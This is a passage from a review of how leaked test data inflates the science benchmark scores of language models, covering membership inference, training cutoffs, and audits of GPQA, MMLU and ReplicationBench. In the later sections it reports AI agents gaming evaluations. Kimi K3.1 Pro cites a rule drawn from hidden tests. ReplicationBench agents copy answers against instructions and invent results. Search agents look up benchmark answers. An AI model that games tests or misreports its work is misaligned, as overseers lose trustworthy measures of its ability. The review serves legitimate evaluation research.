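The researchers then tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. They trained two versions of each of three models, one on 10,000 ordinary examples and the other with 500 of those replaced by rewordings of MuSR items, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was higher in the versions trained with rewordings, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of Olmo 3's difference came from the version without rewordings getting worse during training, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The proportion was also realistic only for each individual item, because the MuSR rewordings together made up 5% of the training set.

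The same percentages may not apply to science. A published finding has probably been restated more often than a logic puzzle, but its date gives some protection that a puzzle lacks. The MuSR result also means checking questions one at a time isn't enough. If a science benchmark builds all its questions from the same template, a model trained on some of them may do better on the rest, even though no training document contains their answers.

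### Membership inference on closed models

If the training data is closed, evaluators often turn to membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text:

L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text x, and p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the method labels a text as seen if its loss is below some threshold. But predictable text has a low loss even if the model was not trained on it. Some methods correct for this by looking only at the least expected tokens or by comparing the text with slightly altered versions. BrainBench, a test of predicting neuroscience results, corrects for it by comparing the loss with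 how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

The signal that a model was trained on a particular document is faint. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) explains in its review of earlier work that developers train on huge collections and usually use each document only once, and that most earlier detection methods don't work under those conditions.

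Testing a membership inference method requires some texts that the model has read and some that it hasn't. For models without a published split, researchers have often used dates, treating arXiv papers from before the cutoff as read and later papers as unread. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed why this is misleading. On all eight of the published test sets it examined, "blind" classifiers that used only the texts, without access to the model, did better than the best reported membership inference method.

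| Texts taken as read | Texts taken as unread | Measure | Best method using a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 onwards | Read texts found, at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| arXiv excerpts from before July 2020 | Excerpts from August 2020 | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Read texts found, at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
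| arXiv papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Read texts found, at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen read text above a randomly chosen unread one, so 50% is chance.

The blind classifiers were crude. To distinguish papers written before March 2023 from those written that month, Das and colleagues extracted the years from each paper's citations and guessed "read" if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule identified 10.6% of the read papers with no false positives. Taking both groups from neighbouring months removes most, but not all, of the difference between them. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label for final submissions to a computer vision conference, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March and the conference's deadline was 8 March.

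The blind classifiers have only a tiny lead on two of the arXiv sets, and a method that consults the model might pick up something they miss, but a high score on such a test is no evidence that it does. An evaluator who applied one of these methods to old and new astronomy papers could be measuring each paper's age and reporting it as exposure.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using models with known training data and removing the differences in wording. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that did this for computer code. The organisers trained a classifier on the words in each file and kept only the files that it misclassified. On StarCoder2-3B, the winning entry had an AUC of 0.773, and the other four methods were between 0.563 and 0.597. The winner did nearly as well, at 0.753, on a model that the entrants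 hadn't worked with. But it needs access to the model's internal activity, so it doesn't work on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's service. The filter may also have overcorrected, because files that all fool the same classifier still differ in wording, but in the opposite direction. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is another benchmark designed to control for such confounders.

### Why membership inference cannot prove training use

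Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better methods won't solve the basic problem. To prove that a developer trained on a text x, someone has to show that the evidence would be unlikely if the developer hadn't. That means keeping the false positive rate low:

FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S | f was trained without x ]

T is the test result for the model f, such as its loss on x, and S is the range of results that count as proof. The probability is over repeated training runs without x. Nobody outside the company can calculate the rate for a commercial model, because they don't have those runs, which are the same baseline that is missing for counterfactual memorization.

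Testing the method on other texts that the model hasn't read doesn't solve this, because the model could happen to do unusually well on x for reasons that don't apply to those texts. Comparing x with unpublished drafts of the same text doesn't solve it either, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that hasn't read the books would still assign the real name a much higher probability, because it has read Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. The same problem would arise with the DESI paper, because a model may have learned much of its content from press coverage alone.

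The argument is aimed at copyright lawsuits, where the main danger is a false accusation. An evaluator usually worries instead about wrongly concluding that a model hasn't read something, and the methods are even worse at avoiding that error. On arXiv papers from the neighbouring months, the best method found 2.5% of the read papers at a false positive rate of 1%. Given 1,000 read papers and 1,000 unread ones, it would flag 25 of the read papers and 10 of the unread ones, and miss the other 975 read papers.

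Zhang, Das and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence, including canaries, which are random strings that authors hide in texts before publishing them. If an author picks the string at random from a set X, and the model ranks it among the k most probable members of that set, the false positive rate is at most k/|X|. For example, an archive could add a random nine-digit number to each new paper. A model that had never seen the paper would have at most a 1% chance of ranking the real number among the ten million most probable of the billion possibilities. But canaries work only for papers that haven't been published yet. The same is true of watermarks, which subtly favour certain words throughout a text.

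The best evidence that a model has read an existing paper is that it reproduces a long, unpredictable passage when given a short prompt, as some base models (models with pretraining only) do with benchmark test sets. This doesn't show that the developer used that exact copy, since Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that near-duplicates can be enough for a model to reproduce a text. An evaluator doesn't need to know which copy it was, because either one makes the item unusable as a test of inference.

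### Measuring the effective cutoff

When evaluators can't tell whether a model has read a particular paper, they can sometimes still estimate how recent the model's knowledge is. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model that gives each token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

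Three models trained on the Pile, an open collection, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The dates matched less closely for newer models. RedPajama's model was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from around 2019.

Searching the open training data showed why. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and even a recent crawl contains many old copies. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Developers' software for removing duplicates misses copies with small differences, such as changed citation numbers. One Falcon model's training data contained Wikipedia text copied by other sites, even though its developers had left out Wikipedia's own site.

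The lowest point therefore marks the version the model learned best, which may be years older than the latest one in its training data. If an evaluator took 2019 as the boundary for RedPajama's model and tested it on changes to Wikipedia from 2021, the training data would already contain many of the answers.

Perplexity also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two people. The researchers then used a statistical method to find dates when a model's average score dropped sharply.

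| Model | Cutoff reported by the developer | Cutoff given by the model when asked | Dates of measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
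| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | None | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, and a published cutoff may not apply to every version of the model. Zhang, Dev and colleagues list October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1, which would be too early for it to have read either DESI paper. But a later release, DeepSeek-R1-0528, did well on questions about news up to July 2024, so it could have read the first DESI paper, from April 2024.

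A drop doesn't always mean that the training data ended. After June 2024, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions. It may have lacked the knowledge, or its developers may have trained it not to answer questions about recent events. In the second case, the knowledge could still influence its answers to other questions.

The drops in February 2023 are also suspicious. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops like these reflect separate phases of training. But in their results, at least eleven models from nine companies first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies changed their data in the same week. Perhaps the questions became harder, or the web started to carry less text about each event. Before treating a drop as a cutoff, an evaluator should check whether several unrelated models share it.

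Different sources can also have different cutoffs within one model. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that a developer might collect one source a year before the reported cutoff, and that OpenAI acknowledges using some data from after it. News questions are therefore a poor guide to when a developer last downloaded arXiv. A better test would be to write a few questions about the findings of each month's astronomy papers and look for the drop in accuracy there.

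To show that a model couldn't have read an answer, evaluators need the latest date at which it might have received new material. They also need the date up to which its knowledge is reliable, so they can show that it had the earlier findings needed to infer the answer. For Claude Sonnet 4, a cautious evaluator would use only answers published after January 2025, or preferably after the model's release in May 2025, and earlier findings published before February 2023. Evaluators can't safely assume that the model has or hasn't read work from the period of about two years in between.

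### Asking about a paper by its title

A more direct approach is to give a model a paper's title and ask what the paper found. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in *IdeaScientist* for a system that proposes research ideas. Their test papers came from after 1 January 2026, but most of the models they tested came out between March and May of that year, so some of the papers could have been in the training data. They picked 10 of the papers at random, asked each model about their contents, and reported no evidence of recall reliable enough to compromise the evaluation.

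Ten papers are too few to support a strong conclusion. If a model could recall a quarter of all the test papers, it would still have a 5.6% chance of recalling none of the ten (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). With 100 papers, that chance would be practically zero.

A title-only probe has other weaknesses that asking about more papers wouldn't fix. A model may have learned a finding from news coverage without learning the paper's title, or it may decline to answer because it isn't sure. It can also appear to remember a paper it has never seen, because many titles reveal the result, as the headline of the DESI press release does.

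A better probe asks for a detail that the title doesn't reveal, such as the figure of 3.1 sigma, and includes papers published after the model's release for comparison. If the model does no better on the test papers than on the later ones, it is probably guessing on both. Only a positive result is strong evidence, though, because a model that can't state a finding when asked may still favor it when choosing between two options.

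### An order of checks

For a model with open training data, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that the published data belongs to the exact version of the model under test, and that it includes post-training data.
2. Write down the answer in several wordings, along with the paper's title, identifier and main figures, and the earlier findings that the answer rests on.
3. Search the full text for the title, identifier, figures and distinctive phrases, and read the documents that match.
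4. Search by embedding for reworded versions. Check at least the 100 closest candidates for each question, since the closest one alone often isn't a duplicate. Include a known rewording, such as a press release that is in the data, to make sure that the search can find one.
5. Discard the question if any document states the answer. Otherwise, run the same searches for the earlier findings, and keep the question as a test of inference only if they are there.
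6. Publish how much of the data the search covered. If it covered a 1% sample, describe the result as a failure to find the answer in that sample.

For a model with closed training data, the order is different, because dates are more reliable than any test of the model's behaviour:

1. Record the exact version of the model, its release date and its reported cutoff. The release date is a firm limit if anyone can download the model. It is less firm for a model that a company runs itself, because the company can update it.
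2. Find the earliest date on which each answer became public, including rumours and press releases, and discard questions whose answers were public before the reported cutoff. Where possible, use only answers from after the release date.
3. Measure the effective cutoff with questions from the same archive. If the model knows findings from after its reported cutoff, move the boundary later. Never move it earlier because the model seems ignorant.
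4. Ask about details of the remaining papers, with papers from after the release for comparison, and discard any paper that the model recalls.
5. Use membership inference only as an extra reason to discard a question, and only after checking that a blind classifier can't produce the same result. A score that suggests the model hasn't read a paper is not a reason to keep it.
6. Check separately that the model knows the earlier findings, by asking about them directly. If it doesn't, a wrong answer to the main question says nothing about its ability to infer.

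## Checking existing science benchmarks for leaks

Most science scores reported for AI models come from a few public benchmarks. The source of a benchmark's questions largely determines how its answers could have reached a model.

### Where the questions come from

Questions from exams and textbooks are the most exposed, because their answers were public before the benchmark existed. MMLU's 14,042 test questions, in 57 subjects, come from practice exams and other free material online. Crowd workers wrote SciQ's roughly 13,700 questions from passages in science textbooks. Crowd workers also wrote OpenBookQA's questions, such as whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, by combining elementary science facts with common sense. Deleting all three benchmarks from the training data would still leave the textbooks and practice exams in it, so none of the three can show that a model inferred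 something new.

GPQA has 448 new graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by paid experts. Skilled people from other fields answered only about a third correctly, even with free use of the web. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 specialists, and its organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Because the questions in both benchmarks were new, they leak mainly through the benchmarks' own release. But an expert can write a new question about an old result, and a model may answer it by recalling the result.

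To build AstroMLab 1 in 2024, Yuan-Sen Ting and colleagues had a language model write five questions from each of 885 articles in the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*, for a total of 4,425. Reviews summarise findings from earlier papers, so most of the answers were probably public in several places long before the benchmark. It is therefore more useful for checking that a model knows the findings it would need for an inference than for testing the inference itself.

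LitQA2, from the research organisation FutureHouse, contains questions about details that appear in the body of a recent biology paper but not in its abstract. Models are meant to answer by finding and reading the paper, so a correct answer shows successful search or recall. ReplicationBench tests whether AI agents can recompute a paper's results from its data.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Access | Date control | Documented leaks |
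|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Practice exams and other online material | Public | None | 13.8% of a sample found on the web; one base model recited 6.9% |
| SciQ | Science textbooks | Public | None | – |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts | Public | None | One base model recited 85.4% |
| GPQA | New questions by experts | Public, with a request not to repost | None | One base model recited 34.6%; another model trained on reworded items |
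| Humanity's Last Exam | New questions by specialists | Public, with some held back | None | Search agents found answers online |
| AstroMLab 1 | Review articles | A public version | Articles dated 1963–2023 | – |
| LitQA2 | Details in biology papers | Mostly public, with some held back | Recent papers | – |
| ReplicationBench | Results of 19 astrophysics papers | Public | Papers dated 2018–2025 | Models guessed up to 8.3% of answers without computing them |

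A dash is not a sign that a benchmark is clean.

### Test questions that models recite

The clearest evidence of a leak is a model writing out test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 paper by Qin, Xie and colleagues, tested four open-weight base models for this on 20 benchmarks.

Evaluators usually give a base model several solved examples, followed by a question in the same format, and stop it once it has answered. Qin and colleagues instead let the model keep writing until it reached a length limit. Base models tend to continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers compared the generated questions with the rest of the test set, ignoring any already in the prompt.

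A multiple-choice question counted as a match only if the model reproduced the full question, every answer option and the correct answer. The researchers ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and option order, but they didn't accept paraphrases or equivalent formulas.

| Base model | GPQA-Main recited | OpenBookQA recited | MMLU recited | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
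|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 0% | Under 0.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 0% | 0% | Under 0.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 34.6% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE recited 155 of GPQA-Main's 448 questions and 427 of OpenBookQA's 500. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it wrote out the next 15 in test-set order, 14 of them perfectly. Scattered copies on websites would be unlikely to preserve that order, so the training data probably included the test file or a copy of it. MiMo recited none of GPQA-Main or OpenBookQA, but it recited 73.8% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo from the original. An evaluator therefore has to check each benchmark separately.

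A match isn't always evidence of a leak. All four models reproduced 13–14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can write the other. The rates for different benchmarks also aren't directly comparable, because the length limit was 4,096 tokens for GPQA-Main but 256 for MMLU, which left room for only a few questions after each MMLU prompt.

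Qin and colleagues measured the effect on scores by marking every recited question wrong. This moved ERNIE from first place to last, but it assumes that ERNIE would have failed all of those questions without the leak. That is too harsh, since the other three models scored 88–96% on OpenBookQA without reciting any of it. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered 71 of the 73 OpenBookQA questions it didn't recite. Dropping the recited questions from all 20 benchmarks instead would have given ERNIE an average of about 84, still the highest of the four.

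GPQA looks different, because by the same calculation ERNIE correctly answered 76% of the questions it had recited and 50% of the others. The other models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so the leak seems to account for ERNIE's lead there. ERNIE's true average on the 20 benchmarks probably lies between 68.55 and 84, because it may also have trained on questions it didn't recite.

### Leaks that recitation misses

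Qin and colleagues warn that a model that recites nothing may still be contaminated. The strict rule alone can miss a leak. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions, but it recited both the description and the reference solution for only 6.1% of the problems, compared with 96.3% for HumanEval. A model may also learn from a question it has seen too few times to recite, as the Hubble models sometimes did from a single copy.

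The continuation method also works best on base models, because post-training teaches a model to stop after it answers. To check a post-trained model, Qin and colleagues repeated an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker that used Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks that programs grade with hidden tests. They asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions for each task. For 34 of 66 tasks, its list included rules that seemed to come from the hidden tests, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A language model did the counting, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

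One task was to calculate radioactivity in food. Kimi K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction on physical grounds, then rejected it, citing a rule it said was in its instructions. The task contained no such rule, but the hidden test accepted the answer. Someone who saw only the result would have credited the model with good physics.

Reworded questions are harder to detect. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose developers published much of its training data. One dataset, QA-base, was meant to contain reworded questions from the official training portions of 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the release, outsiders who read the dataset found reworded GPQA questions in English and in machine-translated German.

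The cause was a misleading label. Most benchmarks have separate portions for training and testing, but GPQA has only a test set. Hugging Face, the website for sharing models and data, labels a single portion "train" by default. The developers' software selected data by that label, so it took in the whole test. GPQA's files contained a canary string, but the string doesn't help once someone rewords the questions and leaves it out.

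The developers had noticed nothing unusual during training. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the later part of training, while its HumanEval score rose even more, by 18.3 points. The continuation test would probably have missed the leak too, since it doesn't count paraphrases. The outsiders could find the leak only because the dataset was public.

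Droste and colleagues withdrew their GPQA-Diamond scores in both languages, along with a group of held-out results that had included GPQA, and recalculated the overall averages for every model they had compared. They found that the same mistake had also let in TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, and they released a corrected dataset without any of the four benchmarks. But that version of Soofi S had already trained on the GPQA questions, so any new GPQA score for it may still be inflated.

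To prevent another leak, the developers now check each dataset against a list of genuine training portions and search the final training data for word sequences from their test questions. The list would have stopped this leak, but the search might well have missed it, since such filters catch few reworded items. Even the intended dataset may have inflated scores through the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues describe.

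### Searching the web for MMLU

An evaluator who can't see the training data can still check whether the questions are on the web. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, two researchers took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched the web for the first 150 characters of each. They flagged a question if the short extracts from the top five results contained the correct answer word for word and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 18.1% of those in science, technology and mathematics.

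The overall rate is a reasonable minimum for how much of MMLU is easy to find online, but the rates for single subjects are close to meaningless because the samples are so small. The highest, 66.7% for philosophy, is six questions out of nine, which is consistent with a true rate of about 35% to 88%. The search also covered the web in 2026, not any model's training data. A page may have gone online after a model's cutoff, and a developer may have trained on pages that the search engine didn't return.

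The researchers also estimated that contamination raised MMLU scores by about 4 percentage points, but they didn't measure this. They multiplied the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04). A direct measurement would compare a model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions of similar difficulty.

Two further experiments tested six models directly. When GPT-4o reworded 100 MMLU questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. It fell to 54.5% when GPT-4o described the people or things in a question instead of naming them. Some of the drop may have occurred because the rewriting made questions harder or less clear. GPT-4o's own score rose by 8.9 points on the reworded questions.

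In the other experiment, the models had to restore either a hidden wrong answer option or a word removed from the question, and the researchers counted 72.5% of questions as memorized on average. This is almost certainly too high, since a good reader can often supply a missing word from context. The results for DeepSeek-R1 also suggest a technical fault. It never restored a word exactly, and it scored 29.2% on the original questions, although DeepSeek reported about 91% on MMLU. The researchers attribute this to an unusual form of memorization, but software that misread the model's answers would be a simpler explanation.

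### Recomputing published results

A benchmark can make recall less useful by requiring work as well as an answer. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built *ReplicationBench* from 19 astrophysics papers whose results others could reproduce, which they divided into 107 tasks. In one of the easiest, the agent counts the stars in a Gaia space telescope catalogue that meet four conditions. The expected answer is 864,268. The hardest tasks would take an expert several weeks. Each agent receives the paper and its data and has up to six hours. A program then checks whether the final numbers are close enough to the published ones.

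The papers date from 2018 to 2025, so the models could have been trained on most of them. The researchers also had to give the agents the text, because it explains the methods. To keep the answers out, they removed the figures and had a language model copy each paper in paragraph-sized pieces, replacing numbers that would reveal an answer. They then had a model search the edited text for any answers that remained. They instructed the agents not to download the original code, and to return nothing if they couldn't compute a result.

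This prevents models from copying answers out of the paper, but not from recalling them. To estimate how much the models remembered, Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and made the models guess every answer. In a separate run, they gave the agents the papers with the answers left in.

| Model | Normal score | Guessing without running code | Answers left in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
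| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3% | 8.1% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.3% | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| o3 | 13.6% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 8.0% | 11.1% |

The guessing rates are low, but so are the normal scores. o4-mini did no better with six hours and a computer than by guessing. Anyone who knows the field can estimate some values, so a correct guess doesn't have to come from memory. The researchers point out that the guessing rates don't set an upper limit on the effect of memory. An agent that vaguely remembers a result could keep adjusting its analysis until the number looks right.

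Leaving the answers in the papers helped only two of the five models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most, 8.4 points. The researchers saw some agents copy values after several failed attempts, against their instructions. For ten of the papers, authors also read some of the ordinary runs. They judged 80% of them clean, had minor concerns about roughly 10%, and strongly suspected cheating, such as invented results, in the remaining 10%.

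All five models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The guessing test needs repeating for each new model, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the papers and the benchmark's published answers. An extension adds 11 papers whose authors had put the complete workflow on the code-sharing site GitHub, where AI developers often collect training data. Four of the five models scored higher on these papers. Ye and colleagues suggest that the tidy workflows made the tasks simpler, but the code may also have been in the models' training data.

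### Finding the answer during the test

An agent with web access can copy an answer it doesn't remember by searching for a distinctive phrase from the question and opening a page that lists the benchmark's answers. The model's training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the agent reads the page during the test.

In 2025 Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI examined records of search agents taking GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with the correct answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions dropped by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole test is less than half a point (0.03 × 15 = 0.45), which could still matter when two models have close scores. Blocking Hugging Face doesn't stop agents from finding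 any copies on other sites.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't protect them if they come from an open archive, because an agent can open the paper on arXiv and find the answer. LitQA2 is meant to test this kind of search. In a test of inference, the same search makes a question useless, because the agent can look up the answer instead of inferring it.

Evaluators who have a record of an agent's searches and the pages it opened can tell whether it looked up an answer. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), 83% of 24 research systems had public code, but only 38% came with the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. Without a record of the searches, an outsider can't tell whether an agent worked out a result or looked it up.

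### Tests that expire after one use

A more radical solution is to use each test only once, as Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* Their system, ArxivRoll, produces a new benchmark from recent arXiv papers every six months. They keep each benchmark private until they have tested the models, then publish it so that others can check the results. Software writes all the questions, which require the model to put shuffled sentences from a paper in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the passage that comes next.

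This solves two problems of older benchmarks. A model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet, and outsiders can inspect the questions once they are released. The automatic method also gives stable results. When Liang and colleagues generated the computer science test 32 times from the same papers, the standard deviation of Llama 3 8B's scores was below one point.

The protection lasts only while the source papers are newer than the models' training data. Liang and colleagues report results for an edition labelled 2024b, apparently from the second half of 2024. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, whose reported cutoff is January 2025, so its training data could have included the papers even if it didn't include the questions.

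The researchers also use the private tests to measure how much public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. For a public and a private test in the same field, their score is

2 × (public accuracy − private accuracy) / (public accuracy + private accuracy)

A model that scores 90% on the public test and 30% on the private one gets 2 × (90 − 30)/(90 + 30) = 1. But it would get the same value if the only difference were that the private test was harder, so the value doesn't isolate contamination.

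Some of the private scores are also suspiciously low. On the four-option sentence-ordering questions, Qwen3-14B scored around 5% and Phi-4-Reasoning around 2%, while random guessing would give 25%. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, which probably cut off models that reason at length before answering. If such a limit reduced the private score in the example from 30% to 5%, the measure would rise from 1 to about 1.8 with no change in contamination.

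*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that constantly changing the questions makes it harder to track progress over time, while keeping them private makes independent checks harder. The paper suggests publishing questions only as the internal numbers that a model computes when it reads them. A model could continue from these numbers to an answer, but ordinary training requires the text. The numbers would have to be translated for each new model, and nobody must be able to recover the text from them. That may be difficult to ensure if a model can repeat what it has read. Even if the method worked, it would protect only the questions, because the findings they cover would still be in the published papers.

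ArxivRoll's main limitation for science is that its questions, though new, may require no scientific inference to answer. Someone can often put sentences in order by following the grammar and connecting words, without knowing whether the paper's conclusion is true or how its authors reached it. RealMath, which turns theorems from recent arXiv papers into questions with checkable answers, comes closer to testing the findings themselves.

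## Splitting questions by date and reading the gap

Evaluators usually use an archive's dates to compare a model's accuracy on questions whose answers became public before its reported cutoff with its accuracy on later ones. If accuracy falls after the cutoff, they commonly conclude that the model had memorized some of the earlier answers.

Programming tests made this reading popular. For *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Naman Jain and colleagues collected contest problems released since May 2023. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on problems from its official cutoff month, November 2023, onwards. But the drops were mainly on problems from one website, LeetCode. Accuracy on problems from other sites stayed fairly steady.

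Results were similarly uneven in competition mathematics. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), three models earned higher grades on problems from before their cutoffs, which the researchers treated as contamination. The advantage was consistent for the International Mathematical Olympiad but mixed or reversed for some other competitions. The researchers thought differences in difficulty might explain the exceptions.

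### Scores that rose after the cutoff

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in research mathematics. Its questions come only from theorems with a single exact answer, such as a formula for the number of objects of some kind. About 4,000 papers from 2022 contained 14,747 theorems, which yielded only 280 questions. The model receives each question with the paper's text up to the theorem. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all did better on papers dated after their cutoffs than on papers from 2022. The researchers doubted that mathematics had become easier in three years. They suggested that the models knew current topics better because they had trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoffs.

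In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They collected 20,277 arXiv papers in mathematics and physics from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from the theorems, another model filtered out trivial and duplicate ones, and people rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690. That left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers. Each question has one definite answer that takes more than five steps to reach. Eight models answered the questions without web access.

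| Model | Reported cutoff | Physics accuracy, before → after (%) | Mathematics accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | 21.1 → 22.7 | 32.8 → 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 21.8 → 26.2 | 33.0 → 35.8 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 31.3 → 36.2 | 49.1 → 45.6 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 36.8 → 40.5 | 48.8 → 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | 21.6 → 26.7 | 27.9 → 29.4 |
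| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 33.3 → 39.2 | 39.3 → 42.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 15.1 → 15.5 | 24.4 → 19.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 14.3 → 16.8 | 19.2 → 23.3 |

Accuracy rose after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). The average rise was 3.6 points in physics and 0.8 in mathematics.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow. It treats the 16 comparisons as independent, but in each subject all eight models answered the same questions. If the later physics papers happened to produce easier questions, all eight models would score higher on them. The safer conclusion is that scores showed no general drop, although the models could have trained on many of the earlier papers.

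### Different questions from the same papers

Zhang, Dev and colleagues suspected that o4-mini had transformed the papers so much that the models no longer recognised them. They tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions, removing five meaningful terms from each abstract. On 400 of the same papers, accuracy now fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout. On abstracts from the RealMath papers, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for the three models that had improved on the theorem questions.

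The first three falls are small. Even if all 2,000 blanks were independent and split evenly around the cutoff, the standard error of each gap would be about 2 points. All six models moved in the same direction, which is more persuasive, although their results aren't independent because they shared papers. The falls could also have causes other than recall of the abstract. A later abstract may use a term that hardly anyone used before the cutoff, which makes the blank harder to fill even for a model that had memorized nothing.

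The researchers next had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the solution method. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on later problems in the original set, but showed no clear drop by date in the rewritten set.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that the drop is a fragile signal of contamination. The result also supports the original diagnosis for LiveCodeBench. If the later problems had been harder, the rewritten versions should have been harder too, and the drop should have remained. Instead the drop disappeared, which suggests that the models had been recalling the wording of the earlier problems.

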